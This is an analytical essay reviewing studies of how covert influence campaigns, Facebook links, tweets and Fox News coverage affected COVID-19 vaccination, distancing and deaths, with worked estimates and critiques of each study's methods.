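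Refusing Sinovac's vaccine also did not always mean refusing vaccination. According to Fulcrum, Filipinos crowded into centres that offered Pfizer's instead. The harm from a post would therefore depend heavily on how long its readers waited for another vaccine. Waiting a week for Pfizer's made little difference, but Sinovac's was the main vaccine available for about a year, and someone who waited until American vaccines became plentiful in early 2022 went unprotected through the Delta wave.

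Nobody appears to have published a causal estimate of the campaign's effect in the Philippines. Researchers could try to measure it by comparing Twitter users who followed the fake accounts with similar users who did not, and checking whether the followers' opinion of Sinovac's vaccine fell further than their opinion of other brands. They would need archived data, because X removed the accounts after Reuters asked about them.

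### The cross-country study of foreign disinformation

*Social media and vaccine hesitancy* (Wilson and Wiysonge, 2020), often used as evidence that foreign campaigns reduce vaccination, compares whole countries. It combines annual vaccination rates from 166 countries with ratings of how often foreign governments spread false information in each country through social media, on a five-point scale from "never or almost never" to "extremely often". A one-point rise was associated with a drop of 2 percentage points in average vaccination coverage from one year to the next, and with 15% more negative tweets about vaccines in the median country.

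If a country had vaccinated 90% of its children and moved up one point on the scale, the model would predict coverage of about 88% the following year. If that loss recurred every year, coverage would fall to 80% within five years, and a country that moved from the bottom of the scale to the top would lose 40 percentage points over the same period. Social media alone seems unlikely to cause losses that large, which is a reason to suspect that the coefficient also reflects other problems.

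*Misinformation on social media fuels vaccine hesitancy*, Wilson and Wiysonge's summary for a general audience in The Conversation, makes clear that the scale covers false information on any subject. A country could score high because a neighbour lied about its elections, even if nobody mentioned vaccines. Country experts also assign the scores by judgement, and they may see more foreign interference in a country that is visibly in trouble.

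War is the most obvious alternative explanation. A country at war is likely to face heavy hostile propaganda while its clinics close and families flee, so disinformation and missed vaccinations would rise together even if no parent believed the propaganda. Causation could also run the other way if foreign operators target countries where trust is already falling. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing each country with itself over time, but that does not help when a war and a propaganda campaign begin in the same year.

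The study also appeared before the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised in the United States or Europe, so it concerns routine vaccination. Wilson and Wiysonge still concluded that governments should force platforms to remove false anti-vaccination content, a recommendation that needs stronger evidence than a correlation. *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, a systematic review, later misreported the 2 percentage points as 2% and gave the number of countries as 137, which comes from a separate analysis of attitudes.

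### Small audiences and the cost of exposure

The covert campaigns seem to have had a small effect compared with domestic sources of doubt. The military's Philippine accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. If 50,000 real people saw the posts, and each became 1.5 percentage points less likely to want a vaccine, the effect that Allen and her colleagues found for false claims in the United States, then about 750 fewer people would have wanted one. If repetition made the effect twenty times as large, the number would be 15,000, or about 0.01% of the population. Retweets could have carried the posts further, but other evidence suggests that few people shared them. SC Media's *Report details social media takedown of pro-Western influence campaign* describes a 2022 study by researchers at Stanford University and the analysis firm Graphika of a wider set of pro-Western fake accounts,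 including some of the military's. Fewer than one in five of these accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and most posts got no more than a handful of likes or retweets.

The known covert campaigns mattered even less in the United States. Fazze's attack on Pfizer there consisted of a few dozen Facebook posts that drew few reactions, and Reuters found no sign that the Pentagon had targeted Americans. These campaigns cannot explain much of the American refusal of vaccines. State broadcasters could have had more effect because they already have large audiences, but the EEAS gives no figures from which to estimate it.

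Other critics think a campaign does the most harm when it is exposed. *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, takes this view of the American case. News of the campaign led to a Philippine Senate hearing and probably reached far more people than the tweets had. Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Dartmouth, warned that such campaigns can also undermine trust in government health programmes and American vaccines. He cited the backlash against polio vaccination in Pakistan after the CIA used a sham vaccination drive to search for Osama bin Laden.

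This argument is plausible, but it applies more to the next emergency than to the last one. Filipinos learned about the campaign in June 2024, too late for the news to have affected vaccination in 2021. Comparing surveys of trust in American vaccines from before and after that month would be a reasonable test of the argument. Exposure also discredits a government only when people know which government was responsible. Fazze's client avoided being discredited because it was not identified, and this anonymity is one attraction of hiring a private firm.

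There is stronger evidence that the covert campaigns had little direct effect than that being exposed caused lasting damage. But their exposure could do much more harm than the campaigns did directly, because anyone who says that governments secretly lie about vaccines can now point to a true example.

### Paid reach and generative AI

Since then, the Pentagon has tightened its rules. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence, and the policy restricts messages aimed at whole populations, including ones that promote vaccine hesitancy. The Pentagon still does online influence work. In early 2024, the main contractor on the anti-vaccine campaign won a $493 million contract to keep providing such services.

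The methods have changed too. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes Pentagon campaigns since 2022 that buy advertisements and reach millions of people. Some of those people responded with Community Notes, corrections written by users of X, or appealed to Grok, X's chatbot.

By 2021, some influence operations were using generative AI, software that produces new text or images. In the same report as the Fazze case, Facebook described a network linked to people associated with the Myanmar military. A handful of the network's accounts used photos that were probably AI-generated, though it posted about politics rather than health.

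Fazze's failures suggest what a language model could add to a campaign against a vaccine. A model could have translated the Hindi memes into Spanish and Portuguese within seconds and written a different comment for each account, making the spam harder for Facebook's automated systems to detect. It could not have supplied an audience, and the lack of one was the campaign's larger problem. Advertising can supply an audience, but it leaves records. Facebook could see that the accounts it removed had spent about $200 on ads in total, paid mainly in dollars, euros and Russian roubles.

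## How much online content lowered COVID-19 vaccination

Ordinary vaccine-sceptical content reached far more Americans than the secret government campaigns did. Researchers have estimated its effect through survey experiments and by comparing vaccination in places where such content was more and less common. The two best-known US estimates are about 3 million vaccinations lost because of links on Facebook and about 750,000 lost because of tweets. Both estimates rest on untested assumptions, and neither loss would account for more than a few per cent of the deaths.

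### Why the survey experiments disagree

The most widely cited experiment took place in September 2020, when vaccines were still in development. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) tested 8,001 people in Britain and the United States. Some saw five social media posts containing misinformation about the vaccines, and others saw accurate information. The misinformation lowered the share who said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

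Constance de Saint Laurent and colleagues found no such fall in the three experiments in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (2022). In June and July 2021 they recruited unvaccinated people online and showed each person either one invented headline against the vaccines, one invented headline in favour, or only neutral news. In one invented story, a former Pfizer employee died in a suspicious crash just before exposing the vaccine's side effects. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they intended to get vaccinated.

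In the first experiment, with 1,269 people, average willingness to get vaccinated was 4.99 after a hostile headline and 4.96 after neutral news. The second experiment used accurate headlines, including one about rare blood clots after AstraZeneca vaccinations, and willingness again did not drop significantly. In the third, some people saw the same invented headline twice, about three days apart. They rated it as more accurate than people who had seen it once did (2.56 against 2.18 on a five-point scale), but were no less willing to get vaccinated.

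Part of the disagreement comes from how much content people saw. Six points over five posts is a little over one point per post, close to the 1.5 points Allen and her colleagues measured for false claims. The first Irish experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size. If 1 on its scale stands for no chance of vaccination and 7 for certainty, then 1.5 percentage points is 0.09 of a scale point, and the groups were only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a point. However, when de Saint Laurent and colleagues pooled the first and third experiments, people who had seen a made-up headline for or against vaccination were slightly more willing to get vaccinated than people who had seen none (4.86 against 4.71). That counts against even a small harmful effect in their sample. The headlines may have reminded people to get vaccinated, or the hostile ones may have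 annoyed them.

The measures also differed. If six people in every hundred move from "definitely" to "probably", Loomba's measure falls by six percentage points, although most of the six may still get vaccinated. On a seven-point scale, the same six people might move from 7 to 6, which lowers the average by 0.06. Loomba's team also asked participants after every post whether it had made them less inclined to get vaccinated. De Saint Laurent and colleagues suspect that asking this five times produced some of the effect. They hid their own question among others about exercise, screen time and giving to charity.

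Finally, people had more settled intentions by the summer of 2021. In September 2020 they were judging a vaccine that did not exist yet, but by June 2021 they had heard about real ones for months. In the first Irish experiment, participants who had already said they opposed the vaccines averaged 1.84 after a hostile headline and 1.78 after neutral news, while supporters averaged 6.64 and 6.60. Neither group had much room to move further in the direction it already leaned. Those with no strong opinion had the most room to move, but their averages were also nearly the same (4.40 and 4.37). A frightening headline may therefore do more harm early in a vaccination campaign, as in the first months of 2021, than late in one.

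Other experiments also suggest that misinformation changes beliefs more easily than intentions. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) tested 10,600 people and found that misinformation lowered the accuracy of their beliefs by 0.09 on a four-point scale, but it detected no effect on their intention to vaccinate. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider research for the American Psychological Association, describes the effects as typically very large on beliefs, considerably smaller on attitudes and, on average, small on intentions. It notes that few studies have measured behaviour directly.

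### From 130 headlines to all of Facebook

A small effect can still matter if enough people see the content. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated the total effect for Facebook in the first three months of 2021.

Their survey experiments included 18,725 people, and a separate group rated the 130 headlines for plausibility, political leaning and other qualities. According to MIT Sloan, one quality reliably predicted a headline's effect: how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. This was true of both accurate and false headlines.

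The researchers then used software to predict the effects of 13,206 links, about a hundred times the number of headlines they had tested. Large errors on individual links barely affect the total if they cancel out. But if the software consistently overestimated the effect of a common type of headline, the total would be too high.

Finally, they weighted each predicted effect by how many Facebook users had viewed the link. This step produced the surprising result, because exposure varied far more than persuasiveness. The Chicago Tribune's headline about the dead doctor received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. If each view lowered the reader's intention to get vaccinated by one point, the headline would have reduced intended vaccinations by the equivalent of 549,000, about four times the 130,000 that the simple formula gives for all the flagged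 links.

| | Flagged links | Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Views, January to March 2021 | 8.7 million | hundreds of millions |
| Effect of an average view | larger | smaller |
| Change in intention per US Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

All vaccine-related links drew 2.7 billion views, so flagged links accounted for only 0.3% of views. Links from websites with a poor reputation for accuracy accounted for 5.1%. On these figures, if Facebook had removed every flagged link on the day it appeared, it would have prevented about 2% of the total fall in vaccination intentions.

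### From intentions to vaccinations

Across Facebook's US users, a fall of 2.28 points each is equivalent to about 5.3 million people who no longer intended to get vaccinated:

*233 million × 0.0228 ≈ 5.3 million*

An average fall of 2.28 points could mean that 2.28% of users went from certain acceptance to certain refusal, or that every user became slightly less likely to get vaccinated. In the second case, many people who were 95% likely to get vaccinated would become 93% likely, and almost all of them would still do it.

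In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gave a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" that about 3 million more people might have got vaccinated had they not seen the content. This implies that a little over half of the 5.3 million lost intentions became lost vaccinations, with the intention-behaviour gap accounting for the rest.

A headline can weaken someone's intention to get vaccinated without changing whether they do. Someone who reads an alarming headline in January may have forgotten it by April, when a pharmacy offers an appointment. An employer may require vaccination, or a relative may fall ill. Other people always meant to get vaccinated but never got round to it, and for them a headline made no difference. Psychologists have found that intentions are strong but imperfect predictors of behaviour in areas such as drinking and health screening. But those studies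 mostly measure whether people with firmer intentions are more likely to act, while Allen's estimate depends on how behaviour changes when an outside influence moves someone's intention by a point or two.

Vaccination records provide a rough check on the 56% ratio. In surveys from February and March 2021, between 40% and 47% of American adults were hesitant about the vaccine. By the end of 2022, only about 19% of the whole population, including many young children, had not had a dose. So roughly half or more of the hesitant adults must have eventually got vaccinated. People put off by a headline were probably easier to persuade than committed opponents. The ratio therefore looks high for permanent refusals, and 3 million is better treated as an upper estimate, as in MIT Sloan's phrase "as many as 3 million". If only a quarter of the lost intentions became lasting refusals, the number would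 be 1.3 million. The ratio might be too low for delays, which still mattered because a person who waited until the autumn of 2021 faced the Delta variant unprotected.

### Comparing states and counties

Observational studies that use vaccination records don't have to infer behaviour from intention, but surprisingly few use them. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a systematic review, counted 29 studies that linked misinformation to hesitancy or negative views of the vaccines, but only four that linked it to lower uptake.

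Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) conducted one of the largest studies, *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*. They collected 55 million tweets about vaccines from 4 January to 25 March 2021 and identified the home state of about 1.67 million of the users. For each state, they calculated the share of a typical user's vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility websites. States with higher shares vaccinated fewer people per day in the last week of the period, even after the researchers adjusted for poverty, age, race, COVID-19 deaths and the Republican vote. The predicted difference in uptake between the states with the least and the most misinformation was about 20%.

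Pierri and colleagues also examined vaccine hesitancy in 548 counties, using millions of answers to a survey on Facebook. Misinformation was associated with greater hesitancy mainly in Democratic counties. In Republican counties, about 30% of people were hesitant regardless of how much misinformation local users shared. The researchers suggest that hesitancy had already reached a ceiling there.

The researchers used a method called Granger causality to test whether misinformation came before hesitancy. They predicted each county's hesitancy from its hesitancy on previous days, then checked whether adding the previous days' misinformation improved the prediction. It did, with a delay of two to six days. At state level the improvement was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The timing is some evidence against the objection that hesitant people simply post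 more misinformation, but something else could still cause both. If a local television station reports a bad reaction to the vaccine, for example, people may share links about it that evening and change their survey answers later in the week.

Pierri and colleagues say that they have not proved causation, and that they measured what people shared, which may differ from what their neighbours saw. The study's timing also weakens the evidence, because differences in uptake before April 2021 partly reflected supply. They reply that uptake closely followed hesitancy across states, which suggests that demand already mattered.

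*Misinformation versus Facts* (Lyu, Zheng and Luo, 2021) avoids the supply problem by covering the following months, from 19 April, when every adult became eligible, to 30 June. The researchers sorted nearly four million tweets by whether they linked to unreliable websites or to established news outlets. States where more Twitter users posted links to unreliable sites did not vaccinate significantly fewer people. Surprisingly, states where more users posted links to established news did vaccinate significantly fewer.

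The null result is weak evidence that unreliable sites had no effect, because the estimate is imprecise. The coefficient for these sites is −0.34 with a standard error of 0.59, so plausible values run from about −1.5 to +0.8. That range includes −0.96, the coefficient for established news. Only 10,925 users had posted links to unreliable sites, compared with 159,283 for established news, so there are few data from small states.

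The size of the effect for established news is also hard to accept as stated. Lyu and colleagues write in their abstract that each extra 1% of users posting links to such news was associated with about 0.87 fewer newly vaccinated people per hundred residents per day. But the whole country was then vaccinating only about 0.2 new people per hundred per day. They probably entered the share of users as a number between 0 and 1, in which case the effect of one percentage point is a hundred times smaller. The direction of the effect may still be right, since much of what established outlets published about vaccines that spring concerned side effects, as did the Tribune headline. But a comparison of 50 states cannot separate the effect of such stories from the effects of other differences between the states.

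### An epidemic model of anti-vaccine tweets

In a preprint, released before peer review, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) tried to estimate the whole chain from tweets to deaths. Their study and the one by Pierri and colleagues are not independent evidence, because Menczer and Bryden worked on both and both use the same collection of tweets.

Standard epidemic models divide a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. Bollenbacher's team added vaccinated people, and split those who could still catch the virus into willing and unwilling to be vaccinated. The unwilling share, α, changes each day according to this equation:

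*dα/dt = (γₚ + γₑ × E) × (1 − α)*

Here E is exposure to anti-vaccine tweets over the previous eight days, γₑ is the rate at which a unit of exposure makes willing people unwilling, and γₚ is the rate at which they become unwilling for any other reason. The last term is the share of people still willing, who are the only ones who can become unwilling. If 40% are already unwilling and the first bracket equals 0.001, the unwilling share rises by 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, that day.

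The researchers used software to identify 2.2 million anti-vaccine tweets, posted between 6 February and 9 August 2021, whose US county was known. They estimated exposure by tracking retweets between counties. They searched for the values of γₑ and the other unknowns that best reproduced the recorded cases and vaccinations in 400 randomly chosen counties. The best-fitting value of γₑ was about 0.21, and zero was very unlikely. From this they calculated that the tweets had led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination, with a plausible range of 572,000 to 926,000. When they instead simulated the same months without any anti-vaccine tweets, the difference was 980,000 people.

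They went on to attribute 29,000 cases and 430 deaths to these refusals. They estimated that an unvaccinated person had a 3.87% risk of a recorded infection over the period and a risk of death of 57 in 100,000. Multiplying these risks by 750,000 gives those totals. The paper then says that vaccination would have prevented 93% of the cases and 94% of the deaths, and presents 29,000 and 430 as the result after this correction, but they are the figures before it. The corrected estimate is about 27,000 cases and 400 deaths. The difference is small. The abstract makes a bigger mistake in saying that 62% of Americans chose not to be vaccinated during 2021, when about 62% had completed the primary series by the end of that year.

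The estimate depends on several causal assumptions. Bollenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for vaccine availability. They assume, without testing this, that whatever determined a county's vaccine supply was unrelated to its exposure to tweets. Their model lets supply change over time only for the country as a whole, so it can't distinguish a county with few pharmacies from one with many reluctant residents.

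Politics creates a similar problem. The model gives each county its own starting level of hesitancy, which accounts for differences that existed in February. But γₚ, the drift towards refusal for other reasons, is the same in every county. If Republican counties turned against the vaccine faster during the spring because of what politicians or cable news hosts said, and were also more exposed to anti-vaccine tweets, the model would count that faster shift as an effect of the tweets.

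The exposure formula could make this worse. It averages the number of anti-vaccine tweets from the counties whose posts local users retweeted, then divides by the local population. If users in two counties retweet the same sources in the same proportions, but one county has a tenth of the other's population, the smaller county's exposure score is ten times as high. Small counties therefore tend to score high, and if their residents were slower to get vaccinated because of politics or distance from a clinic, part of the estimated effect would reflect living in a small county.

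To defend their finding, the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among counties at random, and the effect disappeared. But shuffling would also destroy an effect of politics or county size, so this test cannot rule those out. The retweet network did not match the pattern of Facebook friendships between counties, which makes it less likely that the study was really measuring the effect of Facebook. The researchers' model also predicted the data better than one without any hesitancy. That supports including hesitancy, but a fairer test of the tweets would compare their model with one in which people become hesitant only for reasons other than tweets.

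In the equation, unwilling people also never become willing. By August 2021, the model had about 113 million people who were unwilling and still able to catch the virus, up from 86 million in February. By the end of 2022, only about 64 million Americans had not had a dose. Some of the 113 million were probably children under 12, who could not yet get a vaccine, and others later changed their minds. The model would count both groups as refusing. Even in the model, tweets explain only 750,000 of the 27 million people who became unwilling in those six months, or less than 3%.

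### How many deaths the estimates imply

Neither estimate covers the whole period when vaccination could have saved people. Extending both to the end of 2022 requires the number of lost vaccinations, the risk of dying while unvaccinated, and the share of those deaths that vaccination would have prevented:

*deaths = lost vaccinations × risk of death while unvaccinated × share preventable*

Bollenbacher and colleagues put the last two terms at 57 in 100,000 and 94% for February to August 2021. Multiplying these by 3 million lost vaccinations gives about 1,600 deaths. But most of the Delta wave and all of the Omicron wave came later, so an estimate that includes them must use a higher risk.

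By CDC counts, about 150,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in those six months and about 470,000 between then and the end of 2022, roughly three times as many. The unvaccinated population was on average about half as large in the later period. If nearly all the dead were unvaccinated in both periods, an unvaccinated person's risk was about six times as high in the later period. But vaccinated people made up a growing share of deaths, and if they were half of the later deaths, the risk was only about three times as high. Adding the first six months gives a total risk of four to seven times the initial 57 per 100,000, or about 230 to 400 per 100,000.

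| Content | Lost vaccinations | Deaths through 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged Facebook links | 66,000 | 140–250 |
| Anti-vaccine tweets | 750,000 | 1,600–2,800 |
| Unflagged sceptical Facebook links | 3 million | 6,500–11,300 |
| Unflagged sceptical Facebook links, with no intention-behaviour gap | 5.3 million | 11,500–20,000 |

The first row applies the same 56% ratio to flagged links that Allen's estimate implies for the rest.

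About 620,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between February 2021 and the end of 2022. The tweets and the unflagged links would account for between 0.3% and 2% of those deaths, depending on which row and which risk are used. Even if everyone who lost the intention to get vaccinated had never changed their mind, the share would be about 3%. The two estimates should not simply be added, because they cover different months and some people used both platforms.

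The calculation assumes that everyone who was put off stayed unvaccinated until the end of 2022, which makes the figures too high, since many hesitant people changed their minds. It also keeps the vaccine's protection against death at 94% throughout, which is high for the Omicron period. However, it leaves out anyone infected by the people who were put off, which makes the figures too low. It also gives everyone who was put off the average risk for an unvaccinated person, although the risk depends heavily on age. There would be far fewer deaths than the table suggests if the headlines mainly put off people in their twenties, and many more if they mainly put off people in their seventies.

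### Videos, repetition, conversation and favourable content

The Facebook estimate covers links to web pages. It leaves out uploaded videos, pictures, and posts and comments in users' own words, although Facebook's internal researchers had worried about such comments. The Twitter estimate covers the text of tweets, and Bollenbacher and colleagues say Instagram and TikTok still need study. Neither estimate would include a video of a crying nurse, which might persuade more people than a headline does.

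The effect of repetition is harder to judge. Van der Linden and colleagues report that people find a claim more believable each time they see it, and that the first few exposures increase belief the most. The third Irish experiment also found that repetition made hostile vaccine headlines more believable, but it found no effect on intentions. It tested no more than two exposures, and some people saw far more than that. During the 2016 election, 1% of American Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. If months of constant exposure change people in a way that two exposures cannot, the experiments would miss it, and the harm would fall mostly on a small group.

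Neither estimate fully accounts for the effect of online content passed on in conversation. A grandmother who never uses Facebook may decline the vaccine because her son described the Tribune story at dinner, and Allen's figures would not include her. Bollenbacher's team tested a version of their model in which hesitant people made others in the same county hesitant, but dropped it for simplicity because it gave similar results for the effect of tweets. The 750,000 therefore does not include people persuaded by someone who had read the tweets.

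Accounting for these three omissions would probably raise the estimates, while accounting for favourable content would lower them. Vaccine-related links on Facebook drew about 12 views per user in three months, and most of those views were probably of links that did not attack the vaccine. The 2.28-point estimate excludes any increase in vaccination that those links caused. If they received 2 billion of the 2.7 billion views, an average gain of 0.27 points per view would have cancelled the fall. The estimate of 3 million therefore covers only the effect of the sceptical links, and US vaccination without Facebook could have been higher or lower.

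The evidence is mixed on whether favourable content makes people more willing to get vaccinated. In the second Irish experiment, people who saw accurate headlines in favour of the vaccines were slightly less willing to get vaccinated than people who saw neutral news, perhaps because any mention of vaccines reminded them of blood clots. *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (2021), a survey study, found that people who had seen more fact-checks of vaccine rumours were more willing to get vaccinated. This association was nearly as strong as the negative association between seeing the rumours and willingness (0.032 for fact-checks, −0.035 for rumours). But people who come across fact-checks may have favoured vaccination already.

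## Masks, distancing and party division

Clinics and pharmacies recorded who got a vaccine, but nobody recorded who wore a mask or kept their distance, so researchers studying these precautions rely on self-reports and phone location data. They also have no equivalent of the Facebook study by Allen and her colleagues. The evidence that online misinformation made people less careful is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it reduced vaccination. The best studies of precautions are about television.

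### Surveys of misinformation and distancing

For *Consequences of Online Misinformation on COVID-19*, Kim and Tandoc (2022) surveyed 1,023 residents of Singapore in February 2020 and followed up in March and April, with 540 still taking part by April. In February they asked how often people had come across four false claims online: that gargling with mouthwash, eating garlic, rinsing the nose with saline or getting a pneumonia vaccine prevents COVID-19. In March they asked people whether they believed these measures worked and whether they felt overloaded with information. In April they asked what people had done.

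People who had seen more of the claims in February were much more likely to report trying the remedies and slightly less likely to report distancing. People whose exposure was one standard deviation higher scored 0.09 standard deviations lower on distancing, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale where the average answer was 4.67.

Kim and Tandoc propose that exposure affects behaviour through false belief and information overload, but their results for distancing give little support to either link. Believing false claims about garlic or mouthwash did not predict less distancing. Feeling overloaded did, with a coefficient of −0.25, but the indirect effect of exposure on distancing was not statistically significant. To measure overload, Kim and Tandoc asked people whether most of what they heard about COVID-19 seemed far-fetched, and whether they had stopped caring about new information.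 Someone who thought the virus was exaggerated would agree with both, so the scale may partly measure doubt about the threat.

The survey followed people over time, which is better than questioning them only once, but it did not adjust for how careful they already were in February. Kim and Tandoc acknowledge that they cannot confirm causation. They also cite surveys from South Korea and from five national samples in which people who believed more misinformation reported taking fewer precautions. Those surveys cannot confirm causation either, because people who dislike the rules may welcome claims that make the rules look unnecessary.

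### Two hosts on the same channel

Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson hosted the two most popular opinion programmes in the United States, back to back on Fox News, a cable channel with a mostly conservative audience. Before 2020 the programmes covered similar subjects in similar ways. Carlson began warning about the virus in January, while Hannity mostly ignored it or played it down until early March, and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March their coverage had largely converged.

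Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, used this disagreement to study how television affected behaviour among people who watched the same channel and had roughly similar politics. They surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over. Compared with viewers of other Fox programmes, Hannity's viewers reported starting precautions, such as washing their hands more and avoiding large events, four to five days later, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier.

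Viewers who already thought the virus was overblown may simply have preferred Hannity. To get around this, Bursztyn and colleagues looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with opinions about the virus. Some people turn on the television at a regular hour and watch whatever their favourite channel is showing. An area will therefore have more Hannity viewers if many people there watch television during his hour and Fox News is popular locally. The researchers predicted his advantage over Carlson in each area from this product:

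*share of households watching television during Hannity's hour, leaving out Fox viewers × Fox News's market share outside the two hosts' hours*

They also controlled for both terms separately, so a county did not count as more exposed just because its residents liked Fox News or stayed up late.

By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's led to 26% more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March 2020. A simpler comparison of counties, adjusted for their politics, age, income and health, gave an increase of 4%. Bursztyn and colleagues consider the simpler estimates a plausible lower bound.

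American deaths were doubling roughly every three days at the time, so an area with 26% more deaths was only about one day ahead of its neighbour. A delay of several days among some residents could plausibly explain that gap. The figure doesn't mean that Hannity's coverage raised the final death toll by a quarter.

The timing supports a causal explanation. The two programmes differed most in mid-February, the difference in precautions peaked about two weeks later, and the effects on cases and then deaths followed at intervals of about two weeks. A permanent difference between the counties would not obviously produce that sequence.

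The main objection is that the method works only if the predicted viewing pattern was linked to deaths only through these two programmes. The pattern might also have changed how much people watched other Fox hosts, or have been more common in places that the virus happened to reach first. The researchers found no significant correlation between the pattern and any county characteristic they checked, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out strong correlations with income and with the Black and Hispanic shares of the population. When they left out five states with large early outbreaks, including New York and Washington, the result became borderline. Phone data also showed an effect on staying at home of at most 0.8 percentage points, so any effect on deaths must have come mostly from behaviour the phone data did not measure, such as keeping a distance and skipping large gatherings.

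### Channel position and staying at home

The earlier example of a natural experiment with cable channel numbers comes from Simonov, Sacher and colleagues' *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020), which used the channel's position in local line-ups to estimate its effect on how many people stayed at home. They found that 10% more viewing lowered the proportion staying at home by 1.3 percentage points. The peer-reviewed version, Simonov and colleagues' *Frontiers* (2022), used data from about 8 million phones and put the figure at 0.76 points. The direction is the same, but the drop of about 40% shows how much the size of the estimate depends on the details of the analysis. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported the lockdowns, were inconclusive.

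The result is hard to interpret mainly because channel numbers rarely change. People in a town where Fox News had a low number in 2020 had probably watched more of it for years. They might have learned to distrust scientists, or become more Republican, long before the pandemic. Simonov and colleagues say they cannot separate these effects from those of the pandemic coverage. They do offer some evidence that the coverage mattered, because the effect was largest in late March and April, when the White House was endorsing distancing and several Fox hosts were still attacking it.

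Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Fox News on Health Behavior during COVID-19*, used the same method and also found less distancing. They estimate that lowering Fox News's channel number by 38 added about 11 minutes of viewing a week for the average household, and that residents then spent an extra 3.5 minutes outside the home each day, or nearly 25 minutes a week. Eleven more minutes of television a week seem very unlikely to have caused this alone. Years of earlier viewing, or conversations with neighbours who watched, seem a more likely explanation.

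Ash and colleagues also found lower spending on a group of products that included masks, hand sanitiser and cleaning supplies. They found no significant effect on infections or deaths, but the estimates were positive and too imprecise to rule out a real effect. This does not contradict the study of the two hosts, because Fox News as a whole carried both Carlson's warnings and Hannity's reassurance.

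Much of what the hosts said would have been hard to flag as false. Simonov and colleagues report that on 10 March Hannity told viewers there had been about 30 deaths in the United States, most of them linked to one nursing home, and that 26 people had been shot in Chicago over the weekend. As with the Chicago Tribune headline, the problem was what the audience would conclude. Viewers also seem to treat such programmes as a source of facts. Bursztyn and colleagues offered people a reward for correctly guessing a statistic and let them choose a clip to help. Three-quarters of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme over a news programme, and raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference.

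These studies show that media coverage can change how people behave in an epidemic, but their estimates can't be applied directly to Facebook. A regular viewer may spend an hour a night watching a host they have trusted for years, whereas most posts get a few seconds of attention.

### How party predicted precautions

Republicans took fewer precautions than Democrats almost from the start of the pandemic. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* reports a survey from 20–23 March 2020, about a week after the United States declared a national emergency. The survey found party differences in hand-washing and distancing, even after adjusting for a wide range of demographic and geographic factors.

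Phone location data show the same thing without relying on self-reports. *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) found less distancing in areas with more Republicans, after controlling for local rules, population density, cases and deaths. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2020) used data from 15 million phones a day. It found that between March and May, counties that voted for Trump in 2016 showed 14% less distancing than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. How a county voted predicted distancing better than its number of COVID-19 cases, population density or median income did.

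Phone data are an imperfect measure of distancing. A phone that leaves home may belong to someone driving to a factory or walking alone in a field, and Republican counties have more jobs that people cannot do from a laptop. County averages also do not show whether the people moving around were Republicans. A Johns Hopkins University review of *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* urged caution because of such measurement problems. But surveys of individuals also show a partisan gap. Allcott and colleagues found that Republicans reported less distancing than Democrats and judged the risk differently.

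The gap did not close as people learned more about the virus. *Partisan Pandemic* (2020) analysed 1.1 million survey responses from April to September 2020 and found that party explained willingness to stay at home better than public health concerns did, and increasingly so. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, followed the gap until February 2021 and found that it persisted even among people at high risk of dying. These people had the strongest reason to seek out information, so a lack of information among Republicans probably does not explain the gap on its own.

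There is less direct evidence on masks. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites research in which party was the most important predictor of mask use and local rules did not offset the difference between parties.

### Deaths among Republicans and Democrats

Gollwitzer and colleagues also linked the difference in distancing to later infections and deaths in Republican counties. But counties differ in many other ways, such as their residents' age and distance to a hospital. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) instead compared individuals, by matching death records in Ohio and Florida to voter registrations. They measured excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and accounted for age and county.

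In the two states studied, registered Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates until the spring of 2021. After every adult became eligible for a vaccine, the rate among Republicans rose well above the rate among Democrats. The gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates. The data did not include the vaccination status of those who died, and the two states may not represent the country, but the timing strongly suggests that vaccination explains much of the difference.

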